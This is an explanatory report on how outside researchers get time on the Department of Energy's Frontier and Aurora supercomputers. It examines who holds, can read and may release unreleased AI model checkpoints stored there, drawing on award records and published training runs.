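# Outside users of US Department of Energy supercomputers and the custody of unreleased AI model checkpoints

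## What the allocation programs grant and what a checkpoint is

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns two of the fastest supercomputers in the world, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Outside researchers submit proposals to compete for time on both. Most of them simulate physical systems such as reactors, climates or molecules, and some train AI models. Training a model produces a series of saved files called checkpoints, which at these laboratories are kept on government storage that many unrelated projects share. Who can access an unfinished model there depends first on how the department allocates time on its machines and on what a checkpoint contains.

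### The facilities and the machines

Frontier and Aurora each belong to a user facility, which the DOE Office of Science, the department's arm for basic research, defines by a list of conditions. A user facility is open to anyone interested, whatever their nationality or employer, and merit review decides who gets time. Users who intend to publish their results pay nothing, while those who want to keep results private pay the full cost. The facility must also not compete with what the private sector already offers. A neutron source meets this condition more easily than a machine that trains AI models, because cloud companies rent out large clusters of AI chips.

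The government owns the laboratories, but contractors run them, as the DOE Office of Science's *Contract Management* page describes for Oak Ridge. The contractor there is UT-Battelle, a company formed by the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle Memorial Institute, and its contract runs to 31 March 2030, according to a DOE contract list (2026). UChicago Argonne LLC, a University of Chicago subsidiary, manages Argonne for the Office of Science. The department has renewed its contract for five years from 1 October 2026, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The people who administer the storage therefore work for a contractor, and a university that wants access to Frontier signs its agreement with UT-Battelle, not the department.

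The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) run the supercomputers at their respective laboratories. Both serve only unclassified research, and every user logs in remotely, according to DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025). Users can therefore store files at either centre without visiting it.

A supercomputer is many separate computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, a guide for first-time users, lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier. Each node has one 64-core AMD processor and four AMD MI250X accelerators. Each accelerator appears to a program as two GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A node therefore has eight GPUs, each with 64 gigabytes of fast memory, and the whole machine has about 75,000. Frontier's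 peak speed is 2 exaflops, or two billion billion calculations a second (OLCF, 2026). Aurora, which Intel and HPE built, has 10,624 nodes, each with two Intel processors and six Intel GPUs.

The centres grant time in node-hours, each being the use of one node for one hour. Frontier could supply about 82 million node-hours a year if it ran continuously. An award of 2 million would occupy the entire machine for about nine days, or a fifth of it for about six weeks.

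### Three routes to computing time

Three programs give out nearly all of this time. DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* splits it 60–30–10 between INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) and a reserve that the directors of each centre control. ASCR is Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the department's office for computing. The current terms, from INCITE's call for 2027, DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for ALCC and the two centres' own pages, are these:

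| Program | Share of each machine | Award on Frontier or Aurora | Length | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours expected, sometimes more | One to three years | Once a year, for time from January |
| ALCC | 10 to 30% | At most 2 million node-hours | One year, renewable up to three | Once a year, for time from July |
| Directors' reserve | About 10% | Typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier | Up to 12 months at Oak Ridge; three to six months, renewable, at Argonne | Any time |

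INCITE is the most competitive program. Applications for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June, with awards expected in November. An international panel of scientists judges each proposal's merit and likely impact, which counts most, and staff at the centres judge whether the team's software can make good use of the machine. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers then chooses the projects. Projects with multi-year awards are reviewed again each year. One tenth of the computing time goes to an early-career track for researchers within ten years of their doctorate.

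INCITE welcomes AI projects, and in OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering*, ALCF director Michael Papka named large-scale AI applications among the program's uses. AI projects must meet the same test of need as other projects. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* says the campaigns INCITE selects "typically cannot be performed anywhere else". This requirement is how the program complies with the rule against competing with private suppliers.

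Outside scientists and computing experts review ALCC proposals, but program managers from across DOE choose the projects with the department's priorities in mind. For July 2026 to June 2027, ALCC has 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. No project may request more than 2 million on either machine, and DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* explains this limit as a way to spread the hours fairly. If 20 million is the full 30 percent of Frontier, INCITE has about 40 million node-hours to award there, enough for twenty awards at the top of its expected range or eighty at the bottom. On 1 November and 1 March, ALCC takes back part of the unused hours from projects that are slow to use them.

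The directors' reserve exists mostly to let teams adapt and test their code before they apply for a larger award. At Oak Ridge, a resource council and independent referees approve requests. An award of 15,000 node-hours is small compared with the others, but it provides 100 Frontier nodes, or 800 GPUs, for more than six days, which is plenty for a modest AI model. These awards also leave the least documentation. ALCF's *Director's Discretionary Allocation Program* requires neither quarterly nor final reports, and Oak Ridge requires quarterly reports from this group only for industrial projects.

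Argonne has added its own allocation program for AI, which ALCF lists as APEX (AI Program for EXploration). The first projects were due to start on 1 May 2026 and run for two years, subject to a renewal review after the first year, according to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026).

### Who may lead a project

A company or a foreign institution may lead an INCITE project. The call is open to US and non-US researchers and research organizations from universities, national laboratories, industry and federal agencies, regardless of who funds them. Applicants leave their citizenship out of the biographical sketches that reviewers read, so nationality plays no formal part in the scientific judgment. After the award, the laboratory vets each foreign participant before opening an account.

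ALCC's position on foreign institutions is less clear. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* admits funded researchers at "a university, lab, agency, or industry" but does not specify where that institution must be. The work has to fall within one of the department's research areas, and applicants have to name a program manager or sponsor; a proposal without the sponsor's input "will not be competitive". These rules do not exclude, say, a German university with its own money, but the need for a sponsor with a stake in the department's mission probably has much of the same effect as a nationality rule. The two centres open their reserves to industry, universities and government agencies, also without mentioning foreign institutions. The general definition of a user facility favours admitting them.

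INCITE lets a company keep its results proprietary if it pays the full cost. ALCC does not accept projects that need a fully proprietary agreement, although an industrial partner may keep some of its work private if it releases a meaningful set of results and data. An AI developer that wanted to train a model on Frontier and never publish it would therefore apply to INCITE and pay the full cost.

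### Weights and checkpoints

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network successive batches of data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and the fairly short code that describes the network's layout can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall that copy.

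A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at a given training step, often with the extra data needed to resume training. Most of the extra data comes from the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight. Adam, the best-known optimizer for large models, keeps two running averages for every weight. If each number takes 4 bytes, a full checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, while 2 bytes per weight are usually enough to run the model. For 7 billion weights, that is 84 gigabytes compared with 14. A thief who only wants to use the model doesn't need the optimizer data.

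Training programs save checkpoints often because large jobs often fail. If each node fails once every five years on average, a job on 2,000 nodes will lose one about every 22 hours. The nodes work in lockstep, so one failure usually stops the whole job and loses all progress since the last checkpoint. Saving too often also wastes time. A standard approximation puts the best interval between checkpoints at √(2δM), where δ is the time it takes to write a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. With five minutes to write and 22 hours between failures, the best interval is a little under two hours, which produces several hundred checkpoints in a month-long run. Teams delete most of these and keep a few to study how the model changed or to go back to if training goes wrong.

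Users of a shared machine also save checkpoints because the scheduler ends each job at a time limit. A long training run is therefore a series of jobs, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one saved. Between jobs, the model exists only as files on shared disks, sometimes for days while the next job waits in the queue.

An unfinished checkpoint can be valuable. Error tends to fall quickly early in training and slowly after that, so a copy from late in the run may perform nearly as well as the finished model. Whoever took it could also continue training from it without repeating the earlier computing, which may amount to a million node-hours for a checkpoint from halfway through a 2-million-node-hour project. A rival could learn from the file how large the model is and how it is structured before its developer had published anything. And if the developer leaves safety training to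 the end, an early checkpoint will give answers that the released version would refuse.

Not every checkpoint at Oak Ridge or Argonne is worth stealing. Many teams train models for a narrow scientific purpose or plan to publish the weights anyway, and anyone who wants a capable chatbot can download one for free. The cases that matter are models with something the free ones lack, such as unusual training data or an unpublished method, and models whose makers have not decided whether to release them.

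### Four questions about custody

Custody of a checkpoint covers who holds the file, who can read it, who may disclose it, and who must delete it. These can be different parties. The laboratory holds the file, because the disks are in its building and its staff run them. Who can read it depends on the permissions set on the file and its folders, and on which administrators can override them. Who may disclose it depends on the contract. Users who pay nothing get free access because they intend to publish their results, but it is not obvious whether a half-trained model counts as a result, so that has to be settled in the user agreements.

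INCITE's call describes regular backups of all non-temporary user data, so a researcher who erases a checkpoint from a project folder may leave another copy behind. The call also states that the centres "cannot guarantee zero risks" to stored information, and tells applicants to declare sensitive data in their proposals. ALCC applicants fill in a security questionnaire, which DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* lists under three headings: proprietary information, export control and privacy. Model weights have no heading of their own. INCITE's instructions for authors mention checkpointing, but as one of the performance optimizations an AI team might describe. Applicants are therefore left to notice for themselves that their checkpoints might need protecting.

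The evidence on the four questions comes from several kinds of document. Award records list projects, leaders and node-hours, but not what the teams stored. Papers on particular training runs give model sizes and sometimes describe checkpoint practices, but only some teams publish them. User agreements and federal regulations set out duties, and system documentation gives the default permissions, which users can change. Audits and incident reports are the closest evidence of what happens in practice, but they cover only failures that somebody found and made public. For clusters that AI companies run themselves, most of the evidence is the companies' own statements about their security.

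## Who receives computing time, from the award records

INCITE publishes a fact sheet on each project that wins computing time. It lists the principal investigator (the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for its members and data), the co-investigators and their institutions, the node-hours on each machine, and a summary of the science. The sheets are the best public record of who trains AI models on Frontier and Aurora, but they leave out the rest of each team and do not describe how teams store files.

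For 2026 the program received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours in total. It accepted 75, fourteen of them on the early-career track, according to INCITE (2025). The allocations on the INCITE fact sheets add up to 37.6 million node-hours on Frontier, 29.3 million on Aurora and 2.4 million on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine. Together these are about half the time applicants requested. Fifty-one projects have time on Frontier, with an average award of about 740,000 node-hours, and 36 have time on Aurora, with an average of about 815,000. Fifteen projects have time on both.

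### Counting the projects

The sheets do not label projects as AI, foreign or company projects, so counting them requires rules. A project trains a large AI model if its sheet describes training, scaling up or fine-tuning a language model or a foundation model, which is a general model trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks. A project has a foreign link if its leader or a co-investigator works at an institution outside the United States, and a company link if one of them works for a business. The contractors that run the national laboratories do not count as companies.

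| | All 75 projects | The nine that train a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at a DOE laboratory | 24 | 6 |
| Leader at a US university or affiliated center | 39 | 2 |
| Leader at a foreign institution | 6 | 1 |
| Leader at a company | 4 | 0 |
| Leader at NASA or a museum | 2 | 0 |
| Any investigator at a foreign institution | 21 | 1 |
| Any investigator at a company | 13 | 2 |

Each figure could be slightly low, because the collection holds 75 project sheets but its bookmarks list three more project leaders. The award announcement lists one of them, William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as receiving 210,000 node-hours on Polaris for machine-learned ensembles of extreme weather.

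The number of AI projects also depends on which kinds of model are counted. About twenty projects train some kind of model if the count includes surrogates, which are fast learned approximations of a slow simulation, and learned potentials, which predict the forces between atoms. A Harvard project on batteries and catalysts is a borderline case, because its sheet describes the potentials it will produce as "foundation-level". Most surrogates and learned potentials are small, and few people outside the field would have a use for them.

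### The nine projects that train large models

| Model | Leader's institution | Node-hours for 2026 | Weights planned | Statement on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, for general science | Argonne | 3 million Aurora, 75,000 Polaris | 8 to 400 billion or more | None |
| FeNNix-Bio, for drug discovery | Sorbonne University | 1.3 million Aurora | Not given | A "publicly accessible" platform |
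| Materials model | University of Michigan | 1 million Aurora | Not given | None |
| Veterans' health model | Lawrence Berkeley | 700,000 Frontier, 100,000 Aurora | 100 billion | None |
| Biological network model | Oak Ridge | 750,000 Frontier | 400 billion | Models "open for scientific use" |
| Turbulence model | Oak Ridge | 650,000 Frontier | Not given | None |
| BioM3, for protein design | University of Chicago | 550,000 Aurora, 90,000 Polaris | Not given | None |
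| Phenotype Anything Model, for plant images | Oak Ridge | 520,000 Frontier | Not given | None |
| Genome model | Argonne | 400,000 Aurora | Not given | None |

These nine projects hold 22 percent of INCITE's hours on Aurora but only 7 percent on Frontier. Some of the teams use part of that time to run simulations that produce their data before training. Staff of the department's own laboratories lead six of the nine, and five of those six work at Oak Ridge or Argonne, so the laboratory that stores the checkpoints also employs the person in charge of them. University and company teams do train large models on the department's supercomputers, but this is uncommon.

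AuroraGPT, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne and the University of Chicago, received the largest INCITE award of the year. The project had 770,000 node-hours on Aurora in 2025, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*. Its 3 million node-hours for 2026 would occupy the whole machine for about twelve days. The team plans to train models on general text, code and scientific data, tune them to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make them usable as chat assistants. Each stage produces checkpoints. A full checkpoint of a 400-billion-weight model takes about 4.8 terabytes at 12 bytes per weight, and a copy sufficient to run the model takes about 800 gigabytes.

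That much data is ordinary at these centres. A fusion project led from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory expects each of its simulations on Frontier to produce more than 800 gigabytes, and it plans over a million of them. The runnable weights of a 400-billion-weight model are about the size of one simulation's output, so a monitor that tracked only volume would probably not detect someone copying them.

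The veterans' health model has the checkpoints that most clearly need protecting. It comes from a partnership between the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which holds more than twenty years of electronic health records from millions of veterans. The team has already trained two language models, of 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion weights, entirely on that data. Both can take in only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while an average patient's history is more than 126,000 tokens long. The new award is for a 100-billion-weight model that can read long histories, which the team will use to identify patients at higher risk of suicide and to model how frailty progresses. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, so the weights of the finished model and of every intermediate checkpoint may contain pieces of patient records.

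The biological network model at Oak Ridge carries less risk of this sort. The team starts from Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has already published, and fine-tunes it on data about how genes and proteins interact. A thief would gain only what the fine-tuning added, and the team intends to open the resulting models to other scientists anyway. Of the nine projects, only this one explicitly commits to sharing the models themselves.

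Teams that produce simulation data tend to be more definite about release. An MIT project that will compute more than 2,500 phase diagrams for alloys will make all its data public, and a Purdue team will put its simulations of hypersonic flow on a public server. Each sheet is a one-page summary for a general reader, so one that doesn't mention releasing an AI model does not show that its makers plan to keep it private. The award records are therefore not enough to determine which unreleased checkpoints will eventually be released. They also don't include how many checkpoints a team keeps, who can open them, or when the team must delete them.

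### Foreign and company investigators

More than a quarter of the projects have an investigator at a foreign institution. Germany appears most often, through universities and research centers in Regensburg, Bochum, Bielefeld, Wuppertal and elsewhere. The other institutions are mostly in Western Europe and Australia, with a few in Canada, Hungary, Israel and Taiwan. No sheet lists an institution in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus, the five countries whose nationals face the department's stricter reviews.

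An institution's address is a poor guide to nationality, though. The foreign count would include an American at the Sorbonne but not a Chinese citizen at the University of Michigan. The department also classifies permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals, and the sheets do not list anyone's citizenship.

The sheets also name only senior people. The sheet for the genome model, which aims to analyze whole chromosomes from every domain of life, lists one person, Azton Wells of Argonne. Students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers usually run the training jobs, so they are most likely to handle checkpoints day to day. Twenty-one is best read as the minimum number of projects with a foreign link, and it does not estimate the number of foreign users.

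Companies appear in thirteen projects and lead four, none of which trains a large AI model. JPMorgan Chase simulates an algorithm for quantum computers. General Atomics and Type One Energy study the plasma in fusion reactors. GE Aerospace, working with Boeing and NASA, simulates a new kind of aircraft engine and will use the results to improve design models, partly through machine learning. In the other nine projects, company staff join a team that someone else leads. For example, NVIDIA employees work on nuclear physics and an AbbVie researcher works on cancer drugs. The only company partners on large AI models are Qubit Pharmaceuticals, for FeNNix-Bio, and Deep Forest Science, for the Michigan materials model. No sheet lists anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

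### ALCC awards

ALCC, the smaller program that follows the department's own priorities, awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in July 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Twenty-five of them received time at Argonne, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers*. The 38 million cannot be compared directly with INCITE's total, because ALCC also allocates time on Perlmutter at NERSC, the department's third computing centre, in Berkeley. For the year starting July 2026, the DOE Office of Science call offered a million node-hours on Polaris in addition to the hours on Frontier and Aurora.

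The Department of Energy's *2025 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* documents list investigators, institutions and hours, as INCITE's sheets do. One project, Theseus, is building a foundation model for computational science on Perlmutter, so its checkpoints would not be stored at either leadership centre. On Frontier, a team led from SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory has 350,000 node-hours to extend a model that predicts when the plasma in a fusion reactor is about to become unstable. The team wants the model to keep updating as data arrives, and eventually to help control the reactor. Such a model would have no finished version, so the usual distinction between a checkpoint and a release would not fit it well.

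Two company projects in the same round differ in how much they share. General Atomics has 300,000 node-hours on each of Frontier and Aurora and will put its results directly into a shared database at NERSC, in a folder named on its project sheet. GE Vernova has 500,000 node-hours on Frontier to test its in-house software for simulating gas turbines. Both investigators are GE Vernova employees, and the sheet does not mention publishing data, but ALCC's rules still require the company to release some of its results.

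### The riboswitch award

FeNNix-Bio is the only large model in the 2026 INCITE awards with investigators from abroad, and it also involves a company. The team studies riboswitches, pieces of RNA that turn genes on or off when they bind a particular small molecule or metal ion. Some bacteria depend on riboswitches, which makes them possible targets for new antibiotics. How riboswitches behave depends on how electrons shift around the metal ion, which chemists' usual fast approximations describe poorly.

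The team first uses quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate the behavior of electrons by random sampling, to calculate how RNA interacts with magnesium, calcium and zinc, and how drugs that contain metals, such as the chemotherapy agent cisplatin, bind to DNA. These calculations are very accurate but take a great deal of computing time. The team then trains FeNNix-Bio on the results so that the model can predict the same effects in new molecules with much less computing. The award is for 1.3 million node-hours, equivalent to all of Aurora for about five days. The sheet does not break down the time by stage, but the quantum calculations may well take more of it than the training.

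Argonne's storage therefore ends up holding two valuable things, the model with its checkpoints and the quantum dataset. The dataset would let a competitor train a similar model without repeating the most expensive step.

The records differ on who leads the project. The fact sheet lists Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as principal investigator, with Louis Lagardère, also of the Sorbonne, and Kevin Gasperich and Krystel El Hage of Qubit Pharmaceuticals as co-investigators. The November 2025 announcement lists the same machine, number of hours and subject, but gives the award to Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals, who does not appear on the fact sheet.

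The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility posted the same announcement on its own site, still naming Benali, so that copy adds no further evidence. The counts above follow the fact sheet because it is more detailed and the bookmark in the sheet collection also names Piquemal. The project may have changed leaders after the announcement, or the announcement may be wrong. The announcement also misspells the name of the Michigan materials project's leader. If Benali does lead the project, the table's figure for foreign leaders falls from six to five and the figure for company leaders rises from four to five. The totals for any foreign or company investigator stay the same.

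The difference matters for custody because the principal investigator answers for the project's members and data. If Piquemal holds that role, a professor at a French public university is responsible for a model that a company helped to build; if Benali does, the responsible person is an employee of that company. Neither document covers how the Sorbonne and Qubit Pharmaceuticals divide rights in the weights, or which of them could decide to publish.

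The fact sheet says that researchers everywhere will gain a "publicly accessible computational platform" for predicting which molecules will block a riboswitch. That could mean weights anyone can download, but it could equally mean a website that returns predictions while the weights stay on a private server. Even if the weights were later published, that would not show what happened to the intermediate checkpoints, which teams often keep or delete without announcement.

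### A university model and a company simulation

BioM3 at the University of Chicago is the closest American counterpart. Rama Ranganathan leads the project with one co-investigator, Ravi Madduri of Argonne, and has 550,000 node-hours on Aurora. The model designs proteins from a written description. It first learns from protein sequences and the scientific literature about them to give a protein and a description of its function similar internal representations. A second component, a diffusion model, then starts from noise and refines it step by step into a new sequence that fits the request.

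BioM3 already works at a smaller scale. In laboratory tests, proteins it designed performed the functions specified in their prompts, both in test tubes and in living cells. The award is for scaling it up into a general tool for engineering biological molecules, but the existing model already has obvious value and obvious potential for misuse. In this case there is no company among the investigators and no conflict over who leads, but the fact sheet has even less on release than the one for FeNNix-Bio. It describes a "general-use" model without indicating who will be able to use it.

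All three investigators on Type One Energy's award work for the company, which is developing a stellarator, a type of fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. The award provides 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier, twice BioM3's allocation on Aurora, to simulate how turbulence and impurities would affect the company's planned Infinity Two power plant. The project trains no AI model, so the files the company would want to protect are simulation results about a commercial design. The fact sheet does not show whether Type One Energy is paying for its computing time to keep those results private.

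## Published accounts of training runs on Summit, Frontier and Aurora

Award records show who received computing time, and papers by the teams show what some of them did with it. The papers usually give the size of the model, the amount of training text, the number of GPUs and the test scores, because other engineers want to compare those numbers. They seldom describe where the team kept its checkpoints. Teams also choose which runs to write up, so each paper is good evidence that something happened once, but even many papers together are weak evidence of how often it happens.

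### RedPajama-INCITE on Summit

In early 2023 Meta described the training data for its LLaMA language models but did not release it. Together AI, which sells computing for AI, set out to rebuild the dataset with partners at universities and research groups in the United States, Canada and Switzerland. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. They also describe the models they trained on it through INCITE on Summit, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that preceded Frontier.

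Each of Summit's 4,608 nodes had six NVIDIA V100 GPUs and IBM processors. No prebuilt version of a recent PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, would run on those processors, so the team compiled its own. The V100 also lacked the 16-bit number format that most recent training uses, so the team used an older format with a narrower range, multiplied the error signal to keep small values from being rounded to zero, and made smaller adjustments at each training step. The team trained the 7-billion-weight model on 512 nodes with 1.001 trillion tokens and the 3-billion-weight model on 256 nodes with 800 billion, while other projects were also using Summit.

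The smaller model beat other open models of its size by 3 to 5 points on HELM, a broad set of language tests. The larger one scored 4.1 points below Meta's LLaMA-7B. Weber and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the number format and partly to details of the training data that Meta had not published.

The team made base, instruction-following and chat versions at each size. In May 2023, Together AI published the 3-billion-parameter models and preview copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, which was still in training. It published the finished 7-billion-parameter models in June. An intermediate checkpoint therefore left Oak Ridge during the run because the team chose to make it public.

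In their account of the Summit work, Weber and colleagues explain the compilers, the number formats and the slow network between nodes. They do not say where the checkpoints were stored between jobs, who on the eleven-organization team could open them, or what happened to the copies left on Oak Ridge's disks after publication.

### Two demonstrations on Frontier

The largest model in the Frontier literature was never fully trained. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) examines how fast Frontier could train a model with a trillion weights. All but one of its authors worked at Oak Ridge. Such a model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory, and one Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes, so the team split the arithmetic of each layer across the eight GPUs of a node and spread the layers over 64 successive groups of eight. One copy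 of the model therefore took 512 GPUs, and six copies, each working on different text, took 3,072.

They ran this arrangement for ten steps as a speed test. Even at their largest batch size, ten steps cover about 200 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 20 trillion they mention for a full run. The weights would still have been close to their random starting values, so a stolen checkpoint would have been useless.

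The work on a 405-billion-weight model in *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that Meta had already trained and published. Most of the team are at the University of Maryland, with one co-author in Tübingen, Germany, and another at Berkeley. They used Frontier under an INCITE award to study memorization, the tendency of language models to reproduce their training text word for word. They trained Meta's Llama models, from 7 to 405 billion weights, and a separate 1-billion-weight model a little further on Wikipedia. Three groups of 200 articles appeared once, four times or six times in the new training text, and a fourth group did not appear at all. The team then gave each model the start of an article and counted the article as memorized if the model produced the last 50 tokens exactly.

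Models with up to 13 billion weights memorized less than 1 percent of the articles, even after six passes. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 memorized about 5 percent after one pass, and 47 and 67 percent respectively after six. With only Meta's original training, the 405-billion-weight model could complete more than a tenth of the articles in the fourth group.

These results bear on the veterans' health model, which is due to grow from 13.6 billion weights, about the size at which memorization was rare, to 100 billion. The percentages won't carry over, because Wikipedia articles are not patient records and the rates depend on how a team sets up its training. But larger models will probably still memorize more, which would make the larger health model's intermediate checkpoints more sensitive than those of its predecessors. Singh and colleagues also tested a remedy called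 Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it rarely reproduces a long passage. Memorization fell to roughly the level measured for articles the models had not been retrained on.

The 405-billion-weight experiment used 128 GPUs on 16 nodes and ran for 100 training steps. Singh and colleagues published their training software as open source. They do not mention releasing the retrained weights, which for the larger models contained memorized text, or describe storing or deleting them.

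### Finished models from Frontier

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a Frontier training run. It describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its input through the same few layers many times, so it can use more computation on a hard question without growing larger. The team, with members at Maryland and in Tübingen, trained it with computing time from INCITE. The main run used 4,096 GPUs and processed 795 billion tokens in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, mostly in early December 2024. The team added segments whenever it could get time on the machine. Between segments, the current model stayed on Oak Ridge's disks.

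Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the model came to predict nearly the same thing for every token, and in the other, it learned to ignore its repeated passes. Failed attempts usually leave checkpoints too, and developers have little reason to publish them.

The Huginn team released its training data, its code and some intermediate checkpoints. It also released a model made by averaging the last 75 checkpoints, which suggests it kept dozens of checkpoints from the end of the run. The public received some of these, but the description of the run does not cover who could read the rest or how long they were kept.

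*AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes AstroSage, an astronomy assistant with 70 billion weights. The team was more international, with members at institutions in Japan, Germany and the United States, including Oak Ridge and Argonne, and Microsoft supported the project. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on Frontier in two stages. The first used about 250,000 astronomy preprints, along with encyclopedia articles and textbooks, and took 168,000 GPU-hours. The second trained the model to answer questions and reason step by step, and took another 43,000. The finished model scored 89.0 percent on 3,846 astronomy questions, compared with 82.5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. That matched the best commercial models of late 2025, though the questions mainly test recall.

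The publicly downloadable version of AstroSage is a blend of 85 percent of the second-stage model and 15 percent of one of Meta's own models, with the first-stage model as the base of the calculation, so it is not itself a checkpoint from Frontier. De Haan and colleagues name the first-stage and second-stage models in the paper but do not mention releasing either. A project can therefore publish its result in full and still leave every checkpoint it trained unreleased. That matters little in this case, since the public blend is at least as useful as the models that went into it.

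### Runs on Aurora

Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, all at Intel's Parallel Computing Lab in India, trained one of the largest sets of language models so far reported on Aurora (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, 2026). They trained two models, called Mula, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on 256 nodes and 4 trillion tokens of public text. They stopped training three larger models, with 20, 100 and 220 billion weights, after 100 billion tokens each, because the aim was to show that the software worked at that size. In short tests, they ran the largest on 1,024 nodes.

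They describe their checkpoints in unusual detail. Their software keeps two full checkpoints and always overwrites the older one, so a crash during saving cannot destroy the only good copy. It also keeps weights-only copies from earlier in the run, in case training goes wrong and the team has to go back. Restarting from weights alone, with the optimizer data reset, did not change the training "in any significant manner". A stolen weights-only file may therefore be enough to continue training the model as well as to use it.

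Mula also gives some evidence that the value of an unfinished model to a thief depends a good deal on its intended use. The 7-billion-parameter model matched the finished 1-billion-parameter model's average test score after 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the way through its run. But its score on MMLU, a hard exam covering many academic subjects, only began to climb at around 1 trillion tokens.

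Vooturi and colleagues thank Argonne for access to Aurora but do not name an allocation program. The 2026 INCITE awards include no large AI project led by a company, and a reader relying on award lists could easily miss this run. Vooturi and colleagues also do not state whether Intel released any of the five models or where the checkpoints are now.

Argonne staff built most of AERIS, a weather model with about a billion weights, with one author each from the University of Chicago and UCLA. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne researchers and supercomputers contribute to four projects* (2025) credits it with stable forecasts up to 90 days ahead. The announcement covers the model's speed and accuracy but does not mention a release of the weights.

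### Runs that send weights between sites

In all of these runs the checkpoints could stay at one laboratory until someone chose to move them. In federated learning, by contrast, several sites each train a copy of one model on their own data, then send the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Sites usually do this to train on data that cannot leave a site, such as medical or proprietary records.

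*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a training run across four of the department's machines: Frontier, Aurora, Perlmutter and Polaris. The team reserved 64 nodes on each and trained Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 further on chemistry questions, giving each machine a different group of tasks. Over eight rounds the model's error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model beat every version trained at a single site. In each round, complete copies of the weights moved between laboratories through programs running on login nodes, the shared computers through which all of a system's users enter. A similar paper, *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026), credits an ALCC award and computing time at Oak Ridge, Argonne and NERSC, so at least some of this work runs on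 ordinary competitive allocations.

Kotevska and colleagues count every site with access to the shared model as a leakage risk and recommend checking release risk before anything leaves a site.

One run sent weights out of the country. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes how SURF, the Dutch organization that runs the Snellius supercomputer, worked with a researcher at Oak Ridge to train one model on Frontier, Snellius and LUMI, a machine in Finland. Each site trains for 100 steps, uploads the change in its weights to a central server, and downloads the new average, about 1.3 gibibytes each way. Training continues when sites leave or rejoin. The main three-site run lasted almost 24 hours, and Frontier did more than half of the work. Sites dropped out four times during that run, without any loss or duplication of training data.

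The paper does not give the server's location, but it reports that a signal's round trip to the server took 3 milliseconds from Snellius, in the Netherlands, and 347 from Frontier. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the server was within about 300 kilometers of Snellius. Every round put a current copy of the model on a computer in or near the Netherlands.

It hardly matters that several copies of this model exist, since it has 0.6 billion weights learned from public web text and did worse than a version trained in one place. But a team could use the same method for a model it meant to keep private, and then the permissions on Frontier's disks would protect only one of the copies.

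### Checkpoint sizes and storage quotas

Most teams give the size of their model, so a reader can estimate the file sizes even when the paper does not mention storage. A weights-only copy takes 2 bytes per weight, and a checkpoint that can resume training takes about 12. Vooturi and colleagues count the bytes the same way but put the checkpoint at eight times the size of the weights-only copy, rather than six. Their ratio fits the 16 bytes per weight that GPUs hold in memory during training, which include temporary values that a checkpoint can leave out.

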